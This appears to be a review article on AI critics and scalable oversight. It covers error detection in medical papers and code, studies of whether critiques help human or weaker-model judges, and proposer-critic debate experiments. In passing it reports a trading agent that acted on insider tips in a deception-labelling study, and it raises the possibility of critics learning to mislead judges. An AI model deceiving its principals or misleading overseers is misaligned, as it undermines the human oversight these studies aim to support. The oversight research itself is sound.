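Human experts provided the baselines except on GPQA and TheoremQA, where Recchia and colleagues showed o3 the correct solution next to the flawed one and asked it to find the first error. Its score of 78.5% on GPQA suggests that even a reader with the right answer will sometimes disagree with the experts about where the first error is, so 100% is not a realistic target. The clinicians' low score on the medical questions may also partly reflect disagreement about the labels. A Claude model decided whether two descriptions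 matched, and it may have favoured some styles of explanation.

Scores were lowest for arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for a wrong reason. Both models and people tended to overlook subtle errors in these arguments. This matters for checking critiques, because a critique can also reach the right verdict with a false explanation.

An earlier version of the study breaks down the verdicts and shows that critics with nearly the same F1 can make different errors. On GPQA Diamond Plus, o3-mini had an F1 of 69.5 and GPT-4o had 69.1. But o3-mini rejected 95.8% of the flawed solutions and 44.5% of the sound ones, while GPT-4o rejected 74.9% and 34.1%. A judge who must not miss an error would prefer o3-mini, and one with little time to check objections might prefer GPT-4o.

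The same model can also be strict on one subject and lenient on another. The table gives o3-mini's results as percentages.

| Dataset | Flawed solutions rejected | Sound solutions rejected | Flawed solutions whose error it identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 78.1 | 0 | 66.2 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 95.8 | 44.5 | 61.8 |
| Modified TheoremQA | 98.9 | 23.2 | 74.7 |
| Python650 | 97.8 | 3.5 | – |

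Half of the GPQA solutions are flawed, so about 68% of o3-mini's rejections there were right. If only one solution in ten were flawed, the figure would be about 19%. For at least a third of the flawed solutions it rejected, o3-mini's explanation did not match the experts' account of the first error. Some of those explanations may have described a real later error, but a judge relying on them would often have looked in the wrong place.

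### Errors in medical papers

Newer models do much better at finding known errors, at least in one kind of document. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint on medRxiv that compares 15 language models with human peer reviewers. The Polish technology site Geekweek reports that the team reused a 2008 experiment in which 607 reviewers read papers about clinical trials without knowing that the experimenters had planted errors in them. The reviewers found 27% of the errors. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, and the weakest found more than half.

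The models may have seen the old papers in training, so the team also planted errors in 58 trials from 2026, most published after the models' training ended. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up the originals. The best result on these papers was 99%.

A Russian news report, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), adds that both sets of papers contained the same 14 types of error. Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them. The key limits how much a judge's preferences can affect the scores, but because the winner was also a Claude model, judges from several companies would have been a better safeguard.

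The gap between people and models overstates the difference in ability. Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model doesn't stop looking. The models could also draw on guidelines for clinical trials that were not yet in common use in 2008. Still, *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment in which reviewers found an average of three of nine serious planted errors, and nearly a quarter found one or none.

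The models reported problems in 14% to 29% of papers without planted errors, according to Geekweek. That range doesn't show whether the models that caught the most errors also raised the most false alarms, which readers need to know to interpret the 96% figure.

Some of the apparent false alarms may also be correct. The models criticised unmodified papers from leading journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, most often because the results did not support the conclusions well enough. Such papers can't be assumed to be free of errors. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to count errors in published AI papers. According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, the average for NeurIPS conference papers rose from 3.8 objective errors per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. If medical papers are similar, a critic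 that found nothing wrong with an unmodified paper would often be mistaken.

The results differ greatly from those of a year earlier. In November 2025, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* concluded that models could not reliably detect missing information or methodological flaws in trial reports. That study used a different test, so the scores are not directly comparable.

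Clinical trials follow strict rules, so violations are easier to spot, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* offers a harder test, with 91 real errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. It found significant limitations in 2025 models. A high score from current models on such errors would be stronger evidence than the 96%.

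Scoring reviews by preference doesn't require papers with known errors, but it gives little evidence of their accuracy, because a confident false objection could help a review win if the judge doesn't check it. Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* describes a comparison by two Harvard researchers of 134 human reviews of scholarly papers with reviews by Claude Opus. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors, who saw ten pairs, chose it 87% of the time.

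### Why deployed code reviewers favour precision

Developers who use a critic every day can simply turn it off, so OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in its code reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that defences often fail because they are too slow or noisy for people to keep using. They want the reviewer to make a comment only when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

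*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(verification) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm)

Suppose an uncaught bug would later take up 60 minutes of a developer's time, checking an objection takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to 20 minutes by distracting the developer and reducing trust. An objection is then worth raising if it is more than 37.5% likely to be right. When one answer in ten is flawed, 47% of the objections from the critic in the base-rate example are right, so each objection saves the developer about 8 minutes on average. When one answer in 100 is flawed, each objection loses the developer an average of 24 minutes.

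A nitpick can have negative value even if it is certainly true. If fixing a typo in a comment saves 5 minutes and reading the objection takes 10, the developer loses 5 minutes. But if a severe bug would waste 1,000 minutes, a critic is worth hearing even if only 7% of its objections are right.

No single setting suits every project, so developers can instruct OpenAI's reviewer to report only the most critical problems or as many findings as possible.

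Better information can improve both precision and recall at once. When GPT-5 was given only the changed lines of code, it found many important bugs but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Special training improved the results further.

More computation also helps, mostly by reducing false alarms. In one experiment, the reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs with only a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. When the researchers cut the reviewer's budget, its recall fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. The test included only bugs that an earlier reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed, so it can't show how many bugs both reviewers missed.

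In deployment, nobody has a complete list of the flaws, so developers have to judge critics by how people react to their comments. OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the proposed changes written entirely by its coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. The figure is 53% for comments on changes written by people.

OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a similar method for another company's review bot. A language model lists every suggestion that the bot or a person made about a change and checks which ones appear in the final code. The company defines the bot's precision as the share of its suggestions that developers adopted, and also uses the adopted suggestions to calculate recall.

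Whether developers adopt a comment is an imperfect measure of whether it is correct. A developer may ignore a correct but trivial comment, or follow a mistaken one because the change is harmless. The bigger problem is measuring recall, because a bug that neither the bot nor a person noticed is not counted. A bot could therefore score well while missing the same kind of bug every time. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

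## Whether critiques help people judge

A critic can find most of the known flaws in a benchmark and still not help the person who has to decide whether to accept an answer. Studies of people working with AI help measure three different outcomes, and success on one is easy to mistake for success on another:

- finding more flaws
- writing better reviews, which cover the serious problems without adding false or trivial ones
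- reaching more accurate verdicts, by accepting sound answers and rejecting flawed ones

Suppose a programmer has already rejected the `n_lists` function because every entry in its output is the same list. If a critic then points out a second bug, the programmer knows about another flaw but reaches the same verdict. If a critic persuades the programmer that the correct version crashes, the programmer writes a longer review but wrongly rejects the code.

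### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues tested the first outcome in 2022. Labelers received a question about a long passage and a summary that answered it, and listed as many flaws in the summary as they could. The model wrote one summary for each question, and a person wrote two, one as good as they could make it and one with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labelers worked with or without the model's critiques, which made six conditions. Each question went to six labelers, one per condition.

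In the assisted conditions, the model wrote eight critiques of the summary. Labelers saw them with duplicates removed, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was. They could copy a critique into their list with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of those they used.

Labelers assisted by critiques found about 50% more flaws. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but labelers also found more major and critical ones. Each additional flaw took about a minute to record, and the critiques had no other noticeable effect on time. In an earlier trial, labelers found an average of 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight.

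The critiques also lowered people's opinions of the summaries. Labelers working alone found a flaw in 54% of the model's summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With the critiques, they found a flaw in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

### Why the experiment needed planted flaws

A less welcome possible explanation for these results is that labelers who had to list flaws and saw eight ready-made objections selected invalid ones. That would also produce longer lists and lower ratings.

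The deliberately misleading summaries help rule this out because their writers knew what was wrong with them. Each writer tried to include a serious error that readers would take a long time to notice, and wrote a critique describing it. The writer then checked whether the other labelers had found that flaw and judged whether each of their critiques was valid.

| Result on misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
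|---|---|---|
| Labelers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques the author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

With help, labelers found planted flaws at a rate 18 percentage points higher, though they still missed more than half of them. The increase is probably real, because each of the two rates has a standard error of about 5 points, making the increase about two and a half times its own standard error. The share of labelers' critiques that were valid barely changed, whereas it would have fallen if they had accepted objections indiscriminately.

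Because assisted labelers wrote more critiques, they also wrote more invalid ones. The figures in the table imply about 0.39 invalid critiques per summary with assistance, compared with about 0.23 without it. Anyone relying on the assisted critiques therefore gets more real flaws and more false ones, in roughly the same proportion as without assistance.

Every misleading summary contained a flaw, so the experiment can't show how often critiques turn people against a good summary. The critic had also learned from critiques by the same pool of labelers. Saunders and colleagues describe the effect as making those labelers more careful, which is a smaller achievement than helping people judge work beyond their own ability.

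### Writing better reviews

McAleese and colleagues studied complete code reviews. Contractors either reviewed a program alone or started from a review written by CriticGPT. In the second case, they could keep, edit or delete CriticGPT's comments and add their own. Other contractors then rated the finished reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

People working with CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive reviews than people working alone. The assisted reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer false alarms and nitpicks, though still more than the reviews people wrote alone.

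People working with CriticGPT caught more bugs than people working alone, but raised more false alarms. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, a better balance than the researchers could get by adjusting the length of CriticGPT's critiques. People contributed mostly by deleting CriticGPT's comments, and less often added new ones.

The ratings are weak evidence of whether critiques help people judge if a program is correct. Every program in these tests had a known bug, so a reviewer who rejected them all would have been right every time.

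A more comprehensive review may also miss the most important problems. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers write 72 reviews of small Python and Java programs containing planted problems. Developers reviewed some programs alone, some with a review by ChatGPT, and some with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told the developers that these reviews were automatically generated.

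The developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. Compared with developers working alone, they reported more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones. They mostly looked at the code the review mentioned. Even the complete review saved no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Neither kind of help made them more confident.

ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 at the time, and current critics would probably find more of the serious problems. The tendency to focus on what the critic flags may last longer, since it comes from the reviewers. It also fits the CriticGPT result, in which people filtered the critic's points more than they added their own. If reviewers stop searching on their own, they will miss the problems the critic misses.

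### Selection in the "flawless" answers

Another CriticGPT result seems to be evidence about how critiques affect people's verdicts. When contractors reviewed supposedly flawless ChatGPT answers with a critique, they found a serious problem in 24% of cases. In a separate replication without critiques, the figure was 6%.

Suppose there are 1,000 of these answers, and an unaided second rater would severely mark down 60 of them. If the critic flags 200 answers, including 48 of those 60, the unaided rater would severely mark down 24% of the flagged answers. The critic would then have picked out answers that were more likely to be marked down, without its critiques helping anyone judge them.

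At the other extreme, the critic might flag answers at random. The critiques themselves would then account for the whole increase from 6% to 24%, but some of that increase could come from raters accepting false objections. These answers had no planted flaws to check the critiques against.

The critic probably helped select answers worth reviewing. McAleese and colleagues found that they were more likely to catch a problem when they prioritised answers whose critiques had high reward-model scores. To measure the effect of the critiques themselves, they would have needed a third group of raters to review the flagged answers without seeing the critiques.

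Selection is still useful to a developer who can recheck only some answers. The critic was able to do this here even though it had trained on code and most of these tasks did not involve code.

### Do verdicts become more accurate?

Saunders and colleagues first tried to measure accuracy directly by having labelers compare answers. They treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the truth and tested whether critiques brought a single labeler closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while the model's critiques produced a small one that could have been noise. The researchers dropped the design because it would have needed much more labeling to show an effect.

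Using the judgments of five unassisted people as the standard may have hidden some of the benefit. If a critique reveals a flaw that those five people missed, the labeler's better verdict counts as a mistake.

In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, people did much better after comparing AI critiques, but the AI also chose an answer in those critiques, so the result doesn't settle the question either.

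Finding more flaws improves verdicts only if people don't also reject many more sound answers. Take the increase from 27% to 45% and assume that people reject an answer whenever they find its flaw. If half of all answers are flawed, accuracy rises by 9 points. If one in ten is flawed, it rises by only 1.8 points:

0.1 × 18 = 1.8

Sound answers make up the other 90%, so rejecting 2 percentage points more of them would cancel the gain. None of the critique experiments described here measured how often people rejected sound answers.

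### The October 2026 study of AI assistants

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured people's verdicts, with discouraging results. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. They took the majority or most common answer among three people as the human verdict.

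Illingworth (2026), in the newsletter *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, attributes the study to Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute. Each institution had one author on the paper, but Sampura Research led the project.

Both assistants suggested answers, so neither was a critic. One, which used Claude Sonnet, offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. The other, which used Gemini, split the question into smaller ones and suggested answers where its confidence was high. On one dataset, it suggested answers to 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

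| Human verdicts | Choice of answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, compared with 62.5% alone | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | fell from 36.7% to 20.6% | fell from 36.2% to 21.8% |
| Accuracy where the model was right | rose by 7.3 points | rose by 11.5 points |

The overall figures barely moved because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Sonnet answered 65.3% of the questions correctly by itself, so the change with its assistant was

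0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points

People working alone never saw Sonnet's answers. The 36.7% is how often their verdicts were right on questions that Sonnet, answering separately, got wrong. Calling this the share of AI errors that people "caught" is reasonable if someone later combines the two sets of answers, but the participants were not checking Sonnet's answers.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The available records don't establish that the researchers assigned people to the conditions at random, so some of the difference could come from who was in each condition. On two of the datasets, the separate model answers also came from versions with web search, which the assistants didn't have. The analysis could therefore count a model as right when the advice it gave was wrong.

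Still, there is good evidence that people followed bad advice. Sometimes Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right. In those cases, among people who chose an answer from the list, only 11% picked the right one on the deception questions, and 16% on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. They weren't told which answer Sonnet preferred, but they may have inferred it from the reasons it gave.

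In one example, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The official label was "not deceptive", and all three people working alone agreed. The assistant offered both answers and justified "deceptive" by saying that the agent had tried to obscure the basis for the trade. All three people who saw this chose "deceptive", although they were less confident on average than the people working alone.

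On detailed but unsafe robot plans, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with the list of answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions. Both kinds of help made people more accurate on safe plans. Averaging the results for safe and unsafe plans would hide the more dangerous mistake of approving an unsafe plan.

### What this means for critics

Nobody in the October study received a critique, so it can't show that critiques make people worse judges. A judge could still defer to a critique, because it implies that the answer is wrong even though it offers no replacement to copy. A judge who relied too much on a critic would reject sound answers because of false alarms, or accept flawed ones because the critic found no flaw.

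*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an assistant's output cause over-reliance. An AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind checked sentences from Gemini's responses. It searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Separate groups of people saw different parts of this output. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

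On sentences the fact-checker got wrong, people who saw its verdict with its reasoning or confidence did worse than people working alone. Only the search results with selected quotations significantly raised overall accuracy. With these, people correctly judged 79.3% of the sentences the fact-checker got right, compared with 71.3% alone. They correctly judged 64.0% of the sentences it got wrong, compared with 61.5% alone, but this difference was not statistically significant.

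A critique can resemble either kind of help. The judge has to trust the critic's reasoning when given a critique like "This function is unsafe because it handles lists badly." A critique that gives one line of code to run and the wrong output it will produce is closer to evidence. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that the second kind should cause less over-reliance, but they didn't test such critiques.

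The benefit of evidence also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided accuracy among people from the same pool had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the low-confidence sentences, evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the fact-checker's full output made them less accurate. A critic that helps new raters may therefore need retesting once they have experience.

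The benefits of AI assistance can outweigh the harm from over-reliance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's top two answers gained 17.4 points in accuracy where the model was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy did not fall, although they chose wrong AI answers more often than not. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a better result for legal work, where an assistant recommended whether a case met each requirement. People caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones they followed.

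*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small study in which four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average fell only from 5.75 to 5.25, but the gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrank from five points to one.

The study raises the possibility that detailed critiques anchor people's judgments. The four readers may equally have agreed because the critique was correct, and four ratings of one paper with no known right score can't settle which explanation is true. If anchoring does occur, it would matter for any panel that votes, because a vote corrects individual mistakes only if the members don't all make the same ones. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them any advice, which would at least record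 what they thought without it.

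## Whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge

The studies of people don't show how often a critique makes a judge reject a sound answer. This is easier to measure when the judge is a model, because researchers can show it the same answers with and without a critique and compare every verdict with a known result. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe such experiments in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which they first published in May and added mathematics to in June.

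One model plays both proposer and critic, and a weaker model judges. The critic may agree or disagree with the proposer's solution but offers none of its own. The researchers compared full proposer-critic debate, including rebuttals, against open consultancy, a single critique, and the answer alone.

Nearly every comparison used the same solution in all four, so differences between the verdicts come from what else the judge read.

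The May version covers five pairings of models. The last two columns show how often each model solved the tasks by itself.

| Pairing | Proposer and critic | Judge | Tasks | Proposer solves | Judge solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% |
| Opus | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% |
| Larger Qwen | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% |
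| gpt-oss | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% |
| Smaller Qwen | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% |

The code tasks are almost 1,000 competition problems from CodeContests+, where a program has to pass hidden tests to count as correct. The logic tasks are 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

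### What macro-F1 measures

Most of the proposers' solutions are right, so a judge that approves everything gets fairly high accuracy. The researchers therefore score judges by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 score for recognising right solutions and the F1 score for recognising wrong ones.

A gain in macro-F1 can sound much larger than the change in the number of correct verdicts. If 75 of 100 solutions are right and judge A approves all 100, its accuracy is 75%, but its F1 is 86 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 43. If judge B approves 70 of the right solutions and 10 of the wrong ones, its accuracy is 85%, its two F1 scores are 90 and 67, and its macro-F1 is 78. Judge B leads by 10 points in accuracy and about 36 in macro-F1.

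### Three pairings gained and two did not

The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Pairing | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Opus, logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Larger Qwen, code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss, code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Smaller Qwen, code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

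Full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 on the first three pairings, though the larger Qwen pairing's gain fell to about 7 points with a simpler judge prompt. In accuracy, the gains were 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for Qwen. The researchers found no gain on the last two pairings, but the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than about 3 to 5 points of macro-F1.

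Kenton and colleagues had found a difference in the same direction in 2024. When speakers chose which answer to argue for, judges accepted wrong answers less often after a debate than after consultancy.

The next table splits the judges' mistakes on the three successful pairings by type. Each cell shows the number of wrong solutions accepted, then the number of right solutions rejected, per 100 solutions.

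| Pairing | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 9.2 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Opus | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 19.2 / 0.8 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
| Larger Qwen | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 8.7 / 3.4 |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was mostly in helping judges reject wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues consider this the most important improvement for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards it, while rejecting a right one mostly just withholds a reward.

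However, consultancy made the two logic judges more willing to accept solutions in general, and the results for Opus 4.5 differ when the critic is compared with the answer alone. Adding one critique nearly eliminated its rejections of right solutions, but raised the number of wrong solutions it accepted from 16.0 to 19.2 per 100. Opus 4.5 had been rejecting many correct grids that it could not have produced itself, and it accepted them because the critic agreed.

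### Two conditions for a useful critic

Models are often better at checking solutions than at writing them, which might seem to explain why a critic helps. But this was true in all five pairings, including the two that gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues propose two other conditions:

1. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The judge has to check what the critic claims instead of summarising it.

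For the second condition, Claude Opus read transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict, and recorded whether the judge had done its own checking, such as tracing the program on an input. Restating the critic's claim didn't count. In the table, the first three columns of figures are accuracies calculated from the published error counts, and the last two show how often the judge checked.

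| Pairing | Judge alone | Critic | Judge with one critique | Checked, answer alone | Checked, one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 75.8% | 90.9% | 90.8% | 78% | 100% |
| Opus | 63.0% | 78.1% | 80.0% | 98% | 100% |
| Larger Qwen | 78.3% | 89.4% | 88.7% | 94% | 97% |
| gpt-oss | 83.3% | 79.8% | 82.0% | 67% | 16% |
| Smaller Qwen | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.4% | 61% | 25% |

The gpt-oss critic was less accurate than the judge it was supposed to help, and the smaller Qwen critic was only slightly more accurate than its judge. In both pairings, the judge also checked much less once it had a critique.

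The checking rates are rough, because no person reviewed Claude's labels and the samples for the code pairings have a margin of error of about 10 to 13 points either way. That margin is too small to explain the fall from 67% to 16%.

A bigger problem is that the experiment can't show that each condition matters, because the two either both held or both failed in every pairing. The first condition alone may explain the results, since every judge that read a critique scored within about two points of the critic's own accuracy. To test the second condition separately, the researchers would need to pair an accurate critic with a judge that doesn't check.

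### Did the judges check or copy?

If a judge simply adopts the critic's verdict, the critique works like a score from a discriminator, and the reasons in it have no effect. The June version gives some evidence of this by comparing the judges' recall when the critic was right with their recall when it was wrong.

| Pairing | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen | 0.875 | 0.466 |
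| gpt-oss | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Smaller Qwen | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Elasky and colleagues now think the judges are "likely just rubber stamping", even though the prompt told them to verify the solution themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the larger Qwen judge's 97% checking rate, unless much of the checking was finding support for a verdict the critic had already given.

Their conclusion may be slightly too strong. A judge that copied every verdict would score 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong, but these judges often rejected a wrong critic's verdict. Some of the drop in score when the critic is wrong must also come from difficulty, since critics tend to be wrong on harder tasks. Giving the judge a correct and an incorrect critique of the same solution would separate the effect of the critique from the effect of difficulty.

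In *Blocked Points*, a programming task from the gpt-oss pairing, the critic gave the judge a good objection, but the judge didn't use it. The program printed 4 for *n* = 0, where the right answer is 1. The critic named this input, although it thought the program would print 0. The judge then wrote a table of tests in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for *n* = 0, but the program had no such rule. The judge approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

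The main example of success is the tree-building task from the transcript in which the critic kept to its declared agreement. The program accepted any sum *s* of at least *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. When the judge saw only the program, it reran the sample inputs and approved it. After the debate, the judge worked out the correct bound, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, and rejected the program.

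Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with pointing out the bound and supplying a failing input, but the transcript doesn't support this account well. In its opening, the critic wrongly marked the input *n* = 2 and *s* = 2 as passed, and it still agreed with the proposer later, so the judge overruled it. This is good evidence that the judge could check for itself, but it only weakly supports the claim that a correct objection changed its verdict.

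A logic puzzle from the Opus pairing shows more clearly how a critic can help. The proposer claimed that the output grid was made of four copies of the input, some mirrored. In consultancy, the judge checked only the cells the proposer had already gone through, and approved a grid with 165 wrong cells. In the debate, the critic objected that the input appeared twice, then dropped the point. The judge went back to the objection, checked it against the five worked examples and rejected the grid. Most wrong approvals on the puzzles happened because the judge accepted the proposer's rule without testing it, and here the critic gave the judge a reason to test it.

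A bad critique could also do harm by leading the judge to settle on an opinion too early. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) raises this possibility for critiques that judges write themselves. In 12 of 16 settings, models trained on the verdicts did best when the judge gave its verdict before writing the critique, possibly because a weaker judge anchors on its own mistaken critique. The same could happen when the mistaken critique comes from a separate critic.

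### Rebuttals and a second consultant

Rebuttals changed the results very little. On the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of tasks. On the smaller Qwen pairing, they turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, but the error rate barely changed. On the larger Qwen pairing, they roughly doubled the text, from about 31,000 to 60,000 tokens per task, and nearly tripled the cost, from 2.1 to 5.9 cents.

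A single critique beat consultancy on three of the five pairings and did about as well as full debate on all five. McAleese and colleagues had warned that it might be substantially weaker than either, but they were thinking of human judges, who may need a problem explained in several steps. A model may not need those steps if it can trace a program from a single hint.

The design also limited how much rebuttals could help. The critic agreed with the proposer in roughly 68% to 82% of the debates, which left nothing to dispute, and neither side could change its position. Rebuttals are meant to expose false objections, but critics disputed correct solutions in only 1% to 2% of the logic debates and 3% to 11% of the code debates.

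When a critic did raise a false objection, the proposer's reply could contain the information the judge needed. In one puzzle, the critic worked out the correct grid but misread the proposer's, and reported a 7 in a row that had none. The proposer quoted the row in full, but the critic repeated its claim.

Rebuttals may matter more when models optimise their answers to win. When Arcadia Alignment selected solutions by the judge's score, adding a rebuttal round raised accuracy on two kinds of task and lowered it on a third.

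The researchers also tested whether the critic helped only by giving the judge more to read. They replaced the critic with a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own solution without seeing the first one. On the larger Qwen pairing, macro-F1 was 69.5 with one consultant and 71.7 with two, a difference that could be chance. On the smaller Qwen pairing, adding the second consultant lowered macro-F1 from 69.4 to 63.8. Extra one-sided argument therefore did not reproduce the critic's benefit on the code tasks. The researchers did not run this test on the logic puzzles.

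### How the judge's prompt changed the gain

The original prompt had the judge distrust the proposer's defence and trace an example itself. This sometimes backfired. In one task, the proposer and the critic both correctly said a program worked, but the judge claimed the program would overwrite the last item in a list. The line just above the one the judge cited prevents this.

The researchers removed four blocks of such instructions and ran the larger Qwen judge again. They also tried the 122B model as the judge, which made the judge as strong as the critic. The table gives macro-F1.

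| Judge and prompt | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| 35B, simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| 122B, original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| 122B, simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 |

About half of the original gain over consultancy came from a prompt that made the smaller judge worse when it had no critic. The 7-point gain with the simpler prompt is the fairer estimate. With the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, full debate's advantage over consultancy shrank to 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

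With one critique, every tested combination of judge and prompt scored between 84.6 and 84.7. That would be expected if the critic's verdict largely determines the judge's. Yet the 122B judge scored 5 to 6 points higher with a critique from another copy of itself than with the answer alone, so a separate attempt to find flaws can help even a judge as strong as the critic.

A simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in all four procedures, partly because the judge more often returned verdicts in the wrong format.

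### Objections to the design

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected on the forum LessWrong that this was not adversarial debate and looked more like a "scaffolded grader", a judging model with some extra structure around it. Scalable oversight needs to work when a model is trying to win, so the researcher wanted tests in which the two sides have opposing aims.

Elasky and colleagues accepted the description. They had let the critic agree because they thought this was the fairest comparison with open consultancy. They plan to train models on both opposed and partly cooperative versions. In the cooperative version, a proposer and critic who agree would earn nothing if right and lose points if wrong.

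The objection limits what the results can show, but a developer who wants better labels today can still use a structured grader. The experiment gives no evidence about a critic that has learned to mislead the judge, or a proposer that has learned to get past the critic.

The same commenter worried that macro-F1 might favour debate even if its judges were no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. If half of all solutions are right, a judge that approves a random half gets a macro-F1 of 50, while one that approves a random 90% gets about 40. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, so it could score lower for that reason alone.

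In reply, the researchers calculated what random judges would score if they approved solutions as often as the real ones did. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the figures were 49.8 for debate and 48.7 for consultancy. That accounts for about 1 point of a 14-point gap. They also used Youden's *J*, which is zero for any judge that guesses at random:

*J* = share of right solutions accepted + share of wrong solutions rejected − 1

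Judge A in the earlier example scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and Judge B scores 0.93 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.53. Debate beat consultancy on this measure wherever the researchers had reported a gain in macro-F1. The reply shows that the gains are real, although the accuracy figures better indicate their size.

Lee, another commenter, pointed out that every judge came from the same model family as its critic. A judge might understand a related model's arguments more easily, but it might also miss the same errors. The researchers thought missing the same errors was more likely and said they would test judges with critics from other families. If they are right, such critics could help more than these results suggest.

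### Mathematics and unreliable labels

The researchers initially left out mathematics because models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps. If a critic exposes a bad step, the judge may reject a solution that the answer key marks as right. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers collected olympiad problems from the previous few months, and the models again reached right answers through nonsensical steps.

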